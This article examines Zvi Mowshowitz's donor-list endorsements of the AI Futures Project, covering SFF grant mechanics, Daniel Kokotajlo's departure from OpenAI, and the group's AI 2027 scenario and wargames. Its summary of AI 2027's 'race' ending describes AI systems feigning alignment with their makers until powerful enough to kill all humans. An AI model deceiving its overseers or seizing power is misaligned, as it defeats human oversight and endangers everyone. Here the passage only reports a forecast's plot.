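# Zvi Mowshowitz's recommendation to fund the AI Futures Project

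## The two entries and the people behind them

Zvi Mowshowitz is a writer whose blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, covers artificial intelligence (AI) closely and at length. In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) he listed dozens of charities he thought worth donating to, and he published a second edition, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). Both editions have a strongly favourable entry on the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit that forecasts how advanced AI might arrive and what might follow. Mowshowitz asked readers to donate to the group only in the 2024 entry. In 2025 he praised it just as warmly but said it needed no funding for the time being.

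Anonymous donors fund Mowshowitz to write full time, and he says they never try to influence his decisions. He also runs Balsa Research, a charity working to repeal the Jones Act, a US law that restricts shipping between American ports. His giving focuses on reducing existential risk from AI, which he describes plainly as keeping AI from killing everyone. He favoured groups that work on the problem directly over groups that train newcomers or pass money on to others, partly because he expected other funders to support those. He told readers to use their own priorities instead of his, and to give nothing to a group whose policies they thought bad or whose methods they thought useless. His recommendation of the AI Futures Project is therefore meant for people who already worry about advanced AI and think that forecasting it helps.

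The lists grew out of Mowshowitz's work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations, in these rounds with money from the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. SFF appoints "recommenders" to evaluate applications. When Mowshowitz first served as one, in 2021, he struggled to find worthy applications and could fund everything he liked. In the 2024 round, SFF had more than twice as many applications, of higher quality, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. He found far more good applicants than he could support, so he wrote them up for outside donors. He served a third time in 2025 and combined what he had learned in the two later rounds in the second edition, adding some organisations that had applied to neither. The AI Futures Project applied in the 2024 round, so he first judged it as an evaluator of grant proposals.

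Daniel Kokotajlo is the executive director of the AI Futures Project. According to the group, he used to work on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI, and called for more transparency from the leading AI companies when he left. Mowshowitz bases much of his case for the group on that departure. Kokotajlo was already known as a forecaster before he left. In 2021 he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario covering 2022 to 2026, which his own organisation says has held up well.

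The AI Futures Project, formerly Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc., is a 501(c)(3), a US charity whose donors can usually deduct their gifts from tax. Its best-known work is the 2025 scenario AI 2027. In both entries, Mowshowitz names Eli Lifland as a leader alongside Kokotajlo. Lifland specialises in forecasting AI capabilities, and in early 2026 he ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the American research institute RAND. At that time the AI Futures Project listed five staff, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. The others were Thomas Larsen, who had founded the lobbying group Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, who forecasts the production and use of AI chips; and Jonas Vollmer, the chief operating officer, who also helped to manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation.

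By December 2026 the team had grown to seven. Lauren Mangla, Nicole Sanna and Brendan Halstead had joined, and Vollmer was no longer listed. Mowshowitz named Vollmer as a contact for donors in both editions, so that detail is now out of date, but the group still takes donations online.

### How to read an entry

Each entry opens with four short lines giving the organisation's focus, its leader, the funding it needs and Mowshowitz's level of confidence. A comment follows, from a sentence or two to several paragraphs long, usually with directions for donating. Mowshowitz includes the leader's name partly as a safety check, because he finds the names of organisations in this field highly confusing. In the first version of the 2024 entry, he mistakenly listed the AI Futures Project as "The Scenario Project", and at least one would-be donor could not find a group by that name online. He later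 corrected the name and left a note about the error.

The funding line uses three labels. "Low" means the organisation could probably cover everything it needs with less than about $250,000. "Medium" means it needs between about $250,000 and $2 million, and "High" means it could probably make good use of more than $2 million. Mowshowitz warned that these figures might go out of date quickly and advised anyone planning a large gift to check with the organisation first. In 2025 he kept the same thresholds, although growth across the field had moved many more groups into "High".

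These labels measure how much money a group can use, which is different from how badly it needs the money. A reader of the 2025 edition objected in the comments that a small organisation with a total budget below $250,000 would be labelled "Low" even if it would soon have to close without donations, and that people skimming the list might pass it over. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the AI Futures Project. Its "Medium" label in 2024 meant that it could plausibly use a sum in the hundreds of thousands or low millions, but did not indicate which work would stop without the money.

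In 2025 Mowshowitz gave the group the label "None Right Now", which is not on this scale. He had already used it in the 2024 edition for Psychosecurity Ethics, a project on psychological manipulation by AI, which he expected to need money again later. He wrote "None Whatsoever" for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, because METR had just raised a large sum. He kept both on the list because he admired their work.

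The confidence line shows how sure Mowshowitz was that an organisation was "at least a good pick". "High" means that he had enough information to be confident of this. "Medium" and "Low" mean that he was less sure, often because he had run out of time, and that donors should do more research of their own. Even "Low" was praise, since most applicants to SFF did not make the list. The line does not estimate how far an organisation exceeded that standard, or how much good a further dollar would do there.

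"High" was also a common label. Of the 74 entries in the 2024 edition, 33 carry it, including the two for Mowshowitz's own projects, as do eight of the ten in the category where he put the AI Futures Project. The comment under the group's label was the strongest part of his endorsement. He wrote that this application, more than any other, had made him think "shut up and take my money", an internet phrase for wanting something enough to need no sales pitch.

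Mowshowitz wrote in 2025, as he had the year before, that he had put in well over the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He told readers to assume he had given an organisation less attention than it deserved unless he already knew it from elsewhere. He advised anyone giving an amount that was large for them to do research in proportion. Those giving a little should check only as much as was worth their time, and should not let the checking put them off giving.

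The warning applies somewhat less to the AI Futures Project than to most groups on the list, because Mowshowitz had first-hand knowledge of one of its activities. Before he published the 2024 entry, he had played in its tabletop exercise, a wargame about the arrival of advanced AI, at a conference called The Curve, and by 2025 he had played several more times. But he had formed his high opinion from the application, before the first game, and he published no budget, staffing plan or list of projects that would let a reader retrace his judgement.

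### What changed from 2024 to 2025

The lines for focus and leader are identical in the two editions, but most of the rest of the entry changed. In both, Mowshowitz describes the work as forecasting research, governance research and policy engagement, "in that order".

| | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | First "The Scenario Project", then corrected | The AI Futures Project |
| Place | First in its category, straight after Mowshowitz's own two projects | Second in its category, after Lightcone Infrastructure |
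| Funding needed | Medium | None Right Now |
| Confidence | High | High |
| How to donate | Contact Jonas Vollmer or Eli Lifland | Online donation link, or contact Jonas Vollmer |

The AI Futures Project's fall from first place to second probably means little. Mowshowitz declined to give precise rankings in either year, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which moved ahead, had been directly behind it in 2024. Lightcone runs the web forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California. In 2025 Mowshowitz named it his top pick in any category, while disclosing that he had long-standing relationships with everyone involved and sat on the board of its former parent organisation. His opinion of Lightcone had evidently risen, but nothing in his comment on Kokotajlo's group suggests that he thought less of it than before.

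Mowshowitz narrowed one claim between the two entries. In 2024 he called the AI Futures Project's application the most compelling of all. In 2025 he called it the most compelling in the 2024 round among those where he had no conflict of interest. The new wording leaves Lightcone out of the comparison and may only be a correction for accuracy, but it is the safer version to rely on.

Mowshowitz's other edits replaced an appeal for support with an account of results. In the 2024 entry he said that he liked the project "going forward", and he ended his argument with a call to readers: "We need to back his play." He cut both from the 2025 entry. In place of the call, he wrote that Kokotajlo's move had "already paid off big" and cited the readership of AI 2027, which included the US Vice President. He also added that private donations and a recent SFF grant had left the group comfortably funded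 through the medium term. He kept one argument for giving, the case for retroactive funding, which means paying people as a reward for what they have already done. That argument applies whether or not the group is short of money.

This may be why the donation link stayed. Elsewhere in the 2025 edition, Mowshowitz told readers not to be too afraid of giving an organisation modestly more than it needs, because spare money frees its staff from the strain of fundraising. He also explained that he silently left out any organisation he considered a poor choice for additional donations, even within its own field. Taken literally, that rule implies that he did not think a gift to the AI Futures Project would be wasted, which falls well short of asking readers to give one. He said directly that he would send a dollar, or quite a few dollars, to Lightcone.

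People who hear of the recommendation second-hand can easily miss this distinction. The 2025 list is also available as a website that visitors can sort by mission, funding needed or confidence. When sorted by confidence, it places the AI Futures Project in the top tier beside groups that were actively seeking millions, and a donor can tell only from the funding line that this group was not. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so "None Right Now" remains the most recent entry in the series on the group's funding needs.

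## The reasons given and how well they hold

Mowshowitz thinks highly of the AI Futures Project because of its application to SFF, his experience with its wargame, the way Kokotajlo left OpenAI and, from 2025, the effect of AI 2027. These reasons bear on whether the group deserves support, but they don't show that it needs another donation. Donors disagree about how much need should matter.

### The application and the wargame

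Mowshowitz had compared a large pool of applications and reported no conflict of interest over this one, so his preference is some evidence in the group's favor. Outsiders have little to check it against. The closest public equivalent to the application is *AI Futures Project* (2025), an appeal the group posted on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. In it, the group described a donation as a bet on its team and its broad types of work, not on specific activities. It gave rough odds for its plans, such as a 25–50% chance that new endings for AI 2027 would become a priority. If the 2024 application was similar, Mowshowitz was mainly judging the team.

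Two other donors agreed with his assessment of the team. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made what he called a token donation and described it as a bet on the team's future judgement. Austin Chen, who approved the appeal for Manifund, thought the people involved were reason enough to back the group. Their agreement is weaker evidence than independent judgements would be, because all three men belong to the same small community. Chen said the group had been one of the "most hyped efforts" in his circles, and Nanda had signed an open letter with Kokotajlo in 2024.

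Mowshowitz also advises donors to look for good causes that they know about and others do not, because the "slam dunk" choices have probably found funders already. By that reasoning, the most compelling application in an SFF round may be the one that least needs their money. The AI Futures Project did fill most of its funding gap within a year of the 2024 entry.

His experience of the wargame is better evidence, but only of the game's value, since a wargame can be excellent even if the forecasts behind it are inaccurate. He kept finding time for it, which suggests that he learned something from it. But he had little to compare it with. In 2024 he also recommended Intelligence Rising, another game about AI scenarios, though he admitted that he had never played it. He based that recommendation on its rules, reports from players and his experience of Kokotajlo's version.

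### Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, and his job included forecasting AI progress. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that he had urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023 to "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. According to Kokotajlo, Altman claimed to agree but not much changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

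OpenAI's standard exit paperwork included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison republished, reported that the promise lasted for life and that leavers could not even acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. OpenAI's exit letter (OpenAI, 2024) also stopped any further equity from vesting after the last day of work, but that loss came from resigning, not from refusing to sign.

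Kokotajlo refused. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, put it at $2 million or more. Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. If both of his figures are right, the family would have had about $300,000 left without it.

He told Patel that he and his wife had discussed it at length, consulted friends and taken legal advice. One powerful argument for signing was that OpenAI would never dare to enforce the agreement, so he could sign and still criticise the company. But he expected superintelligent AI to transform the world, probably by the end of the decade, which made extra money seem less important. He also said that he had plenty of money from two years at OpenAI, and that the decision made basically no difference to his family's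 well-being.

Vox published Piper's report in May 2024, and OpenAI backed down within a week. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Documents leaked to Vox suggested otherwise, since Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company told former staff it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former employees from it, unless the promise was mutual. It said in a statement carried by Quartz that people who had refused to sign would also keep their vested equity, so Kokotajlo kept his.

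### Rewarding a risk that paid off

Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo walked away from "what looked to be most of his net worth", which is accurate because Kokotajlo risked the money but did not lose it. That weakens one version of the case for retroactive funding. In proposing a reward, simeon_c suggested that funders might repay part of Kokotajlo's loss and so encourage others to refuse such agreements. Once OpenAI had reversed its policy, there was no loss to repay. Even before that, Kokotajlo had said in the thread that his family was doing fine and that nobody should worry about them.

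Rewarding Kokotajlo's courage is still defensible, because he expected to lose the money when he made the choice. But if sacrifice is the reason for giving, he is not the strongest candidate. He and Patel discussed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Aschenbrenner turned down equity that the company had offered him on the same condition, and as far as Kokotajlo knew, he never got it. A gift to the AI Futures Project is also an indirect way to reward Kokotajlo, since it pays for a whole team. He gains the chance to continue work he chose, and Mowshowitz seems to mean something like this when he writes that the group is how Kokotajlo "wants to speak up".

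Others in the LessWrong thread questioned the plan. One asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by keeping the money and giving it away, and Kokotajlo said he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Another replied that signing such an agreement should probably disqualify a person from leadership and policy roles in AI safety, and that Kokotajlo's fitness for those roles was worth the money he gave up. Another suggestion was to fund legal action against OpenAI instead. A court ruling could protect everyone who left, whereas many of them would never hear that strangers might raise money for them. OpenAI later backed down, which gave departing employees much of that protection without a lawsuit.

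Mowshowitz also credits Kokotajlo with winning other former OpenAI employees the freedom to speak. That is broadly fair, although much of the change was due to Piper's reporting and the anger of the company's own staff. Kokotajlo had expected only a small news story.

It is harder to show that this freedom produced important disclosures. A reader commenting on the 2024 post asked what anyone had revealed in the six months since, apart from the existence of the agreements. Casey Newton had raised a similar doubt that June in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). He found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times story, that Microsoft had tested a new OpenAI model in its Bing search engine without approval from a joint safety board. Microsoft disputed this at the time.

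Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, later reported Kokotajlo's estimate that the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can) had shrunk from about 30 to about 16 within months. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a declaration of lying to employees about his part in the company's exit practices. The staffing figures were new information about safety work, but Markov's charge was again about the agreements, so these reports only partly answer the reader.

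One explanation, suggested by Newton, is that former employees still had a duty of confidentiality. OpenAI had lifted its ban on criticism but still barred them from sharing secrets, and Kokotajlo said he remained bound by what he had signed when he joined. He had kept the right to give his opinion, which is valuable to a forecaster but was unlikely to lead to many revelations. The case for rewarding him therefore depends largely on how he used that right afterwards.

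### Whether AI 2027 improved the debate

Besides citing the Vice President's interest in AI 2027, Mowshowitz wrote that the forecast had left public discussion "much improved". 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Kokotajlo on its podcast, estimated that AI 2027 had about a million visitors in its first few weeks. But a popular forecast can mislead people, so a large audience does not show that the debate improved.

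Mowshowitz was a sympathetic judge, since he had read the scenario before publication, sent the team minor notes, and already believed that advanced AI might kill everyone. For him, a better debate is partly one in which more people take that danger seriously. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could count the same readership as a harm.

The reactions of informed readers who disagreed with the forecast are more useful. Nanda thought the timeline was substantially too fast, but he found the scenario "scarily plausible" and said it had made him notice questions he had neglected, such as whether an AI would try to align its own successor. A review of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine criticised the prediction that a "superhuman coder", an AI better than the best human engineers at the coding involved in AI research, would arrive in March 2027. *AI 2027* had extended a trend in scores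 on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, along an S-shaped curve. The reviewer considered the assumptions overly aggressive and noted that the evidence for that kind of curve came from earlier models. Still, the reviewer felt much closer to the authors than to the average person.

These responses support a modest version of Mowshowitz's claim. AI 2027 gave people who already followed the subject something specific to argue about, and some of them found the argument useful. The responses do not show that it improved the views of the wider public or of officials.

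### What the next $10,000 changes

Mowshowitz tells donors not to think "purely on the margin", asking only what one more dollar can do. If donors fund important projects only when they would otherwise fail, he argues, charities that keep their costs low or protect their core work get nothing. Charities then learn to leave their best projects short of money so that donors will rescue them. In 2025 he added that donors who always insist on being the "funder of last resort" are "defecting", a game theory term for letting others bear the burden of cooperation.

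He tolerates modest overfunding partly for the same reason. He also argues that people who have done exceptional work should get more support than the expected value of their next project justifies, and should not have to prove their worth again every year.

The standard reply is that a gift does good only through what it changes. Suppose a donor has $10,000 to give to one of two groups whose work is equally valuable per dollar. The first has all the money it can use this year, and the second is $10,000 short for a planned project. Most of a gift to the first group would go into reserves or lead a larger funder to give less next time, so suppose it adds only $2,000 of work. Someone else might have filled part of the second group's gap, so suppose a gift there adds $8,000. On these invented figures, the first group's work would have to be four times as valuable per dollar for the two gifts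 to do equal good.

This understates the value of giving to the funded group, because money that a larger funder saves can still do good elsewhere. If the rest of each gift frees the same amount for work half as valuable, the gift to the funded group is worth $6,000 ($2,000 plus half of $8,000) and the other gift is worth $9,000 ($8,000 plus half of $2,000). A donor could reasonably give up that $3,000 of value for the benefits Mowshowitz has in mind, such as rewarding past work and sparing staff from fundraising. A matching pledge, in which another funder promises to add to each gift, would change these figures.

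For the AI Futures Project, though, the incentive argument was much weaker by late 2025. Donors had already given the group enough to be comfortable, so they had not punished it for planning ahead, and Mowshowitz offers no way to tell when a reward for past work is large enough. He also uses marginal reasoning himself when he favours little-known causes partly because a gift there is more likely to pay for something that would not otherwise happen.

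Nanda and Chen both made small gifts earlier in 2025, even though the group still had a large funding gap. Nanda had a budget for grants through Manifund but did not think funding this group was where he could add the most value as a grantmaker. Chen expected larger funders such as SFF and Open Philanthropy to provide ample money. He gave anyway, partly because he thought independent donations helped diversify a group's funding.

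They also had doubts about what more money would buy. The group was raising funds to hire up to five people and had researchers in mind. Chen thought the team already had plenty of researchers and would gain much more from someone who could produce material for a wide audience. He also wanted a version of the wargame that did not need an expert in the room, perhaps online or as a board game, and Vollmer replied that both were possibilities. Nanda said he would be much more optimistic about the group's influence on policy if it hired someone with substantial policy or lobbying experience. Larsen, who was already on the team, had founded a lobbying group, but Nanda evidently thought the team needed more such experience.

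## Where the money came from and how much there was

Chen was right to expect larger funders to step in. In a September 2025 update on Manifund, Vollmer announced a $1.44 million grant from SFF and another $3.05 million from private donors, whom the group has not named. SFF publishes its figures, which are directly relevant to the recommendation because Mowshowitz was one of the people whose judgements determined them.

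### How SFF turns opinions into dollars

SFF runs an evaluation and publishes the grant amounts it recommends, but others pay the grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). The evaluation is called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process".

Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more. In the 2021 round, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and the shape of the curve between those points. Software then allocated the money $1,000 at a time, going through the recommenders in turn and giving each $1,000 to the applicant where that recommender thought it would do the most good.

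Suppose a recommender has $440,000 to allocate. She values the first dollar to group A at 10 points, falling evenly to zero at $400,000, and the first dollar to group B at 5 points, falling evenly to zero at $1 million. The first $200,000 goes to A, at which point another dollar to A is worth 5 points, the same as the first dollar to B. The software then splits the remaining $240,000 so that another dollar stays equally valuable at either group, which gives $40,000 to A and $200,000 to B. A ends up with $240,000 and B with $200,000, although she valued A's first dollar twice as highly. The size of a grant depends on both how much the recommender likes an applicant and how much money the applicant can use.

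Tallinn, as the funder, similarly estimates how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct another dollar. Those estimates determine how much money each recommender controls. He can also adjust the final amounts.

SFF had twelve recommenders in both 2024 and 2025, with six on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The Freedom Track emphasizes preventing AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track emphasizes using AI to help people with little power. SFF also averages the estimates of all twelve recommenders to create a simulated recommender, which it uses to allocate additional money. An applicant's total is the sum of the allocations from the three tracks and the simulated recommender.

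SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) warns against reading these totals as the panel's average opinion. The process favours applicants that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone mildly likes, so one recommender's enthusiasm can be enough for a large grant.

### The 2024 and 2025 grants

*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $505,000 for the AI Futures Project, the thirteenth-largest sum in a table of about 80. A year later SFF recommended $2,035,000, more than for any other applicant in the round. The percentages below are the group's share of each panel's total.

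| | 2024 | Share of panel's total | 2025 | Share of panel's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $71,000 | 0.6% | $1,530,000 | 10.2% |
| Freedom Track | $352,000 | 10.7% | $361,000 | 2.6% |
| Fairness Track | $0 | 0% | $0 | 0% |
| Simulated average recommender | $82,000 | 4.9% | $144,000 | 4.0% |
| Total | $505,000 | 2.7% | $2,035,000 | 5.9% |

The Main Track's recommenders showed almost no interest in the group in 2024, but in 2025 the group received more from the track than any other applicant did. AI 2027 came out between the two rounds and may explain much of the change. The Main Track also had more money to give in 2025, and none of its named recommenders had served on it the year before. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

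Both totals include a speculation grant, a quick early payment that SFF later counts against the full recommendation. Speculators, who are chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, approve these grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one, so the size of a grant is more informative than the fact of receiving it. The AI Futures Project received a speculation grant of $190,000 in 2024, when more than half of those in the table were for $20,000 or less, so at least one speculator evidently thought well of it before the recommenders finished their work.

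After that deduction, $315,000 of the 2024 sum remained to be paid. Epistea, a Czech charity, received the money on the group's behalf. By 2025, SFF listed the AI Futures Project itself as the receiving charity.

The 2025 total of $2,035,000 is larger than the $1.44 million grant Vollmer announced because it also includes a $95,000 speculation grant that the group had already received and a $500,000 matching pledge. Tallinn would pay the pledge only if outside donors gave too.

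Asking for a matching pledge may also have raised the total. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the fund's software gives extra weight to applicants who take some of their money as a matching pledge, because it counts the outside donations that the pledge should attract. SFF does not publish how much difference this made for any one group.

### Mowshowitz's part in the grants

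Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom Track in both years, alongside Nell Watson and an anonymous recommender. That track supplied about 70% of the group's money in 2024 and 18% in 2025. He was enthusiastic about the application, so he very probably directed a good part of the $352,000 the track gave in 2024.

How large a part Mowshowitz played is unknown, because SFF publishes totals for each track and not for each recommender. Watson or the third recommender may have been just as keen to fund the group. The group's subject also suited the track, because the group considers an unprecedented concentration of power a plausible result of advanced AI. The Freedom Track's figures also include choices Mowshowitz didn't make. In 2024 the track recommended $33,000 for the Balsa Policy Institute, the legal name of his charity. Under the rules of the 2021 round, a recommender with a conflict of interest could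 answer questions about an applicant but could not fund it.

Mowshowitz may also have influenced the other tracks, since recommenders discuss applications and revise their estimates as they go. SFF lets recommenders publish their own estimates, so he could show exactly how he rated the group, but his two lists give labels and comments instead.

Mowshowitz disclosed his role in both lists, and nothing suggests that he gained from the group's success. But the 2024 SFF grant partly reflects his opinion, so it is not a fully independent second opinion for donors who have read his entry from that year.

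The 2025 grant is better evidence of wider support, because $1.53 million of it came from the six people on the Main Track. But two of the four who agreed to be named, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, had a connection to the project. They led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Larsen had once worked on AI safety research.

Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote AI 2027, was a Main Track recommender in 2024. This could have been a conflict of interest if he was already working with the group when he evaluated its application, but SFF's announcement does not list declared conflicts, and his place on the panel is not evidence of one. The sum was small in any case. The whole Main Track gave the group $71,000 that year, and Alexander was one of twelve people who contributed to the simulated recommender's $82,000.

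Mowshowitz's influence as a public advocate is harder to find in the figures. The group's appeal on Manifund, *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team* (2025), sought $500,000. Vollmer's Manifund account lists twenty gifts to the appeal totaling $44,022, of which six donors gave $40,000. Donors who explained their gifts mentioned AI 2027 or the quality of the team, and none mentioned Mowshowitz. On the donation site Every.org, one donor thanked Kokotajlo for appearing on the podcast Diary of a CEO.

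These small gifts come to about 1% of the $4.49 million that the group announced in September 2025. The private donors who gave $3.05 million have not publicly said why, and some of them may well read Mowshowitz, so his posts could have brought in a lot of money or almost none. The only visible sign of their effect is the reader who wanted to give in 2024 but could not find the group because they were searching under the wrong name.

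### How much the group needed

In spring 2025 the AI Futures Project sought between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to continue through the end of 2026. The lower figure included no new job offers and the higher one included five, a difference of about $560,000 per extra person over the period. By September the group had announced $4.49 million, about $210,000 short of the higher figure.

The group's staff list suggests that it then hired fewer than five people. At the cost per hire the group had implied, the three who had joined by December 2026 would have raised its funding need to about $3.6 million. Actual spending may have been quite different, but these figures support Mowshowitz's judgement that the group was financially comfortable.

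SFF's evaluators seem to have reached a similar view: once the AI Futures Project had its grant, the panel as a whole mostly saw better uses for additional money. After each round, SFF calculates how its recommenders would have spent a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) gives the group nothing more from an extra $5 million and $80,000 from an extra $10 million. That is 0.8% of the extra money, compared with 2.7% of the money SFF actually recommended. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives it $20,000 of an extra $5 million and $220,000 of an extra $15 million, or 1.5% at most.

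This seems at odds with the 2024 entry, in which Mowshowitz urged readers to give, but it does not show that he was inconsistent. The calculation divides the extra money among all the recommenders according to how much Tallinn trusts each of them, and Mowshowitz alone might have given the group far more.

In its 2024 exercise, SFF listed a further sum only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the applicant's base request. The group's $80,000 presumably qualified under the 10% rule, which would make its base request no more than about $800,000. SFF's $505,000 would then have covered over 60% of the request and left a gap of roughly $300,000 or less. That would put the remaining need near the bottom of Mowshowitz's "Medium" range, unless the group had larger plans beyond its base request.

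At least one online profile of the AI Futures Project mistakenly lists the $80,000 as the amount the group received from SFF. That figure was a hypothetical addition to the actual recommendation, which was more than six times as large.

### The matching offer

Mowshowitz's 2025 entry did not mention that Tallinn had pledged to match outside donations to the group dollar for dollar, up to $500,000, until 30 June 2026. That deadline was still months away when Mowshowitz wrote that the group needed no money. Unless donors had already used up the pledge, a $1,000 gift could have brought the group $2,000.

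Lightcone Infrastructure, his top pick, had a matching pledge of the same size, but it added only $250 to a $1,000 gift, a quarter of the AI Futures Project's rate.

A match like this adds less to a donor's gift if other people would have claimed the money anyway. SFF counts gifts from foundations and large individual donors, even if they were promised before the pledge existed, as long as the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline. One wealthy supporter could therefore have claimed the entire $500,000 for the AI Futures Project. A small donor's gift would have brought in new money from Tallinn only if part of the pledge would otherwise have gone unused. There seems to be no public figure for how much the group claimed.

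The pledge also gave other donors a say in how much Tallinn contributed, which is one of SFF's stated aims for the scheme. Donors who held back because they thought the group had enough money also reduced Tallinn's contribution. If the group had raised the full $500,000 and received the match, it would have had about $5.5 million, some $800,000 more than the most it had asked for, so it would have been reasonable to leave part of the pledge unclaimed.

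### The position at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project says its funding comes primarily from SFF and a major individual donor, along with smaller donations and grants. It does not name the donor or say how much either source provides. Relying on two main sources leaves it exposed if one withdraws, which strengthens Chen's argument for donating to diversify its income.

In 2025 the group was comfortable with its budget through the end of 2026, so Mowshowitz's "None Right Now" label will soon be out of date. SFF planned to announce the main results of its 2026 round in September and expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million across all its rounds that year. By early December it was not clear whether the AI Futures Project had applied or received anything. A past grant does not guarantee another, since SFF changes its recommenders each time and requires a new application.

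SFF generally does not track what recipients do after a grant, so it will not be much help in finding out how the AI Futures Project used the earlier ones. The group's Form 990 would be a better source. Most US charities file this return with the tax authorities each year, and it reports income, spending and assets. Charities must show recent returns to anyone who asks. Before making a large gift, a donor should ask the group for its latest return, its current reserves and its 2027 budget.

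## What the organisation produced

The AI Futures Project published a long scenario, AI 2027, in April 2025 and a second one, AI 2040: Plan A, in July 2026. AI 2040: Plan A sets out what the team thinks governments should do about advanced AI. The team drew on its tabletop exercises for both scenarios, and it regularly updates its forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities.

### AI 2027

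Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean wrote AI 2027 with Scott Alexander, a popular blogger who volunteered to rewrite their material in a livelier style. Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

The story centres on a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable assistants. In 2027 OpenBrain automates its own AI research, and its AI systems build better ones at increasing speed, which the team calls an intelligence explosion. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AIs pretend to share their makers' aims until they are powerful enough to stop, and then kill all humans. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control of the AIs, but power passes to a small group of technology executives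 and US officials.

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each point what would most likely happen next. When they reached the end, they scrapped the draft and wrote it again. They wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. According to AI 2027, they drew on trends in AI progress, about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

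Choosing the most likely next step each time makes a story coherent, but the whole story can still be improbable. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. The authors acknowledged that they were depicting one of many possible futures. They wanted to make specific claims that people could dispute at the time and check later.

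Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, recommended AI 2027 as a way to notice important questions, while adding that nobody can know the future. Kokotajlo has welcomed the scenario "Europe 2031", which he considers clearly inspired by AI 2027.

The Vice President whose interest Mowshowitz cited is JD Vance. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario on his podcast, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, published on 15 May 2025. Vance appeared on the podcast days later, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. He said he had read Kokotajlo's paper but had not listened to the interview. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

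Vance's remark is good evidence that AI 2027 reached the top of the US government, but not that it changed anyone's mind there. His answer cited competition with China, which also drives events in the scenario, but that argument was already common in Washington and he could have made it without reading AI 2027.

### The tabletop exercises

A typical exercise has 8 to 14 players and lasts about four hours. Each player takes a role, such as the US president or the head of a leading AI company, and decides what that person would do as AI becomes more capable. Players have to respond to one another's decisions, and a lone author imagining how a government or company would behave can easily forget to include such responses.

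The group had run about 35 exercises by 2025, and it still offers to run them for others or to let others run their own. It does not seem to have published a later count. No study seems to have compared players' beliefs or actions before and after an exercise, so the evidence of its effect on them comes mostly from their own reports.

The exercises have been most clearly useful in the group's own work, where they can reveal a move the authors had missed or show that a plan depends on someone behaving implausibly. They are weaker evidence about dates, because a game's designers have to assume how fast AI will progress. If they assume progress that is too fast, 25 games can all repeat the same mistake.

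Kokotajlo wants officials to treat such games as seriously as armed forces do. On a podcast from Lawfare, a law and national security publication, he gave the example of Japanese commanders who rehearsed their plan for the Battle of Midway in the Second World War. In one game, the player representing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and destroyed the attackers. The commanders dismissed this result because they believed the Americans did not know they were coming, but the Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle. The example supports wargaming, but it also shows that a good game is of little use if the people in charge ignore the result.

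### A most likely year is not a median

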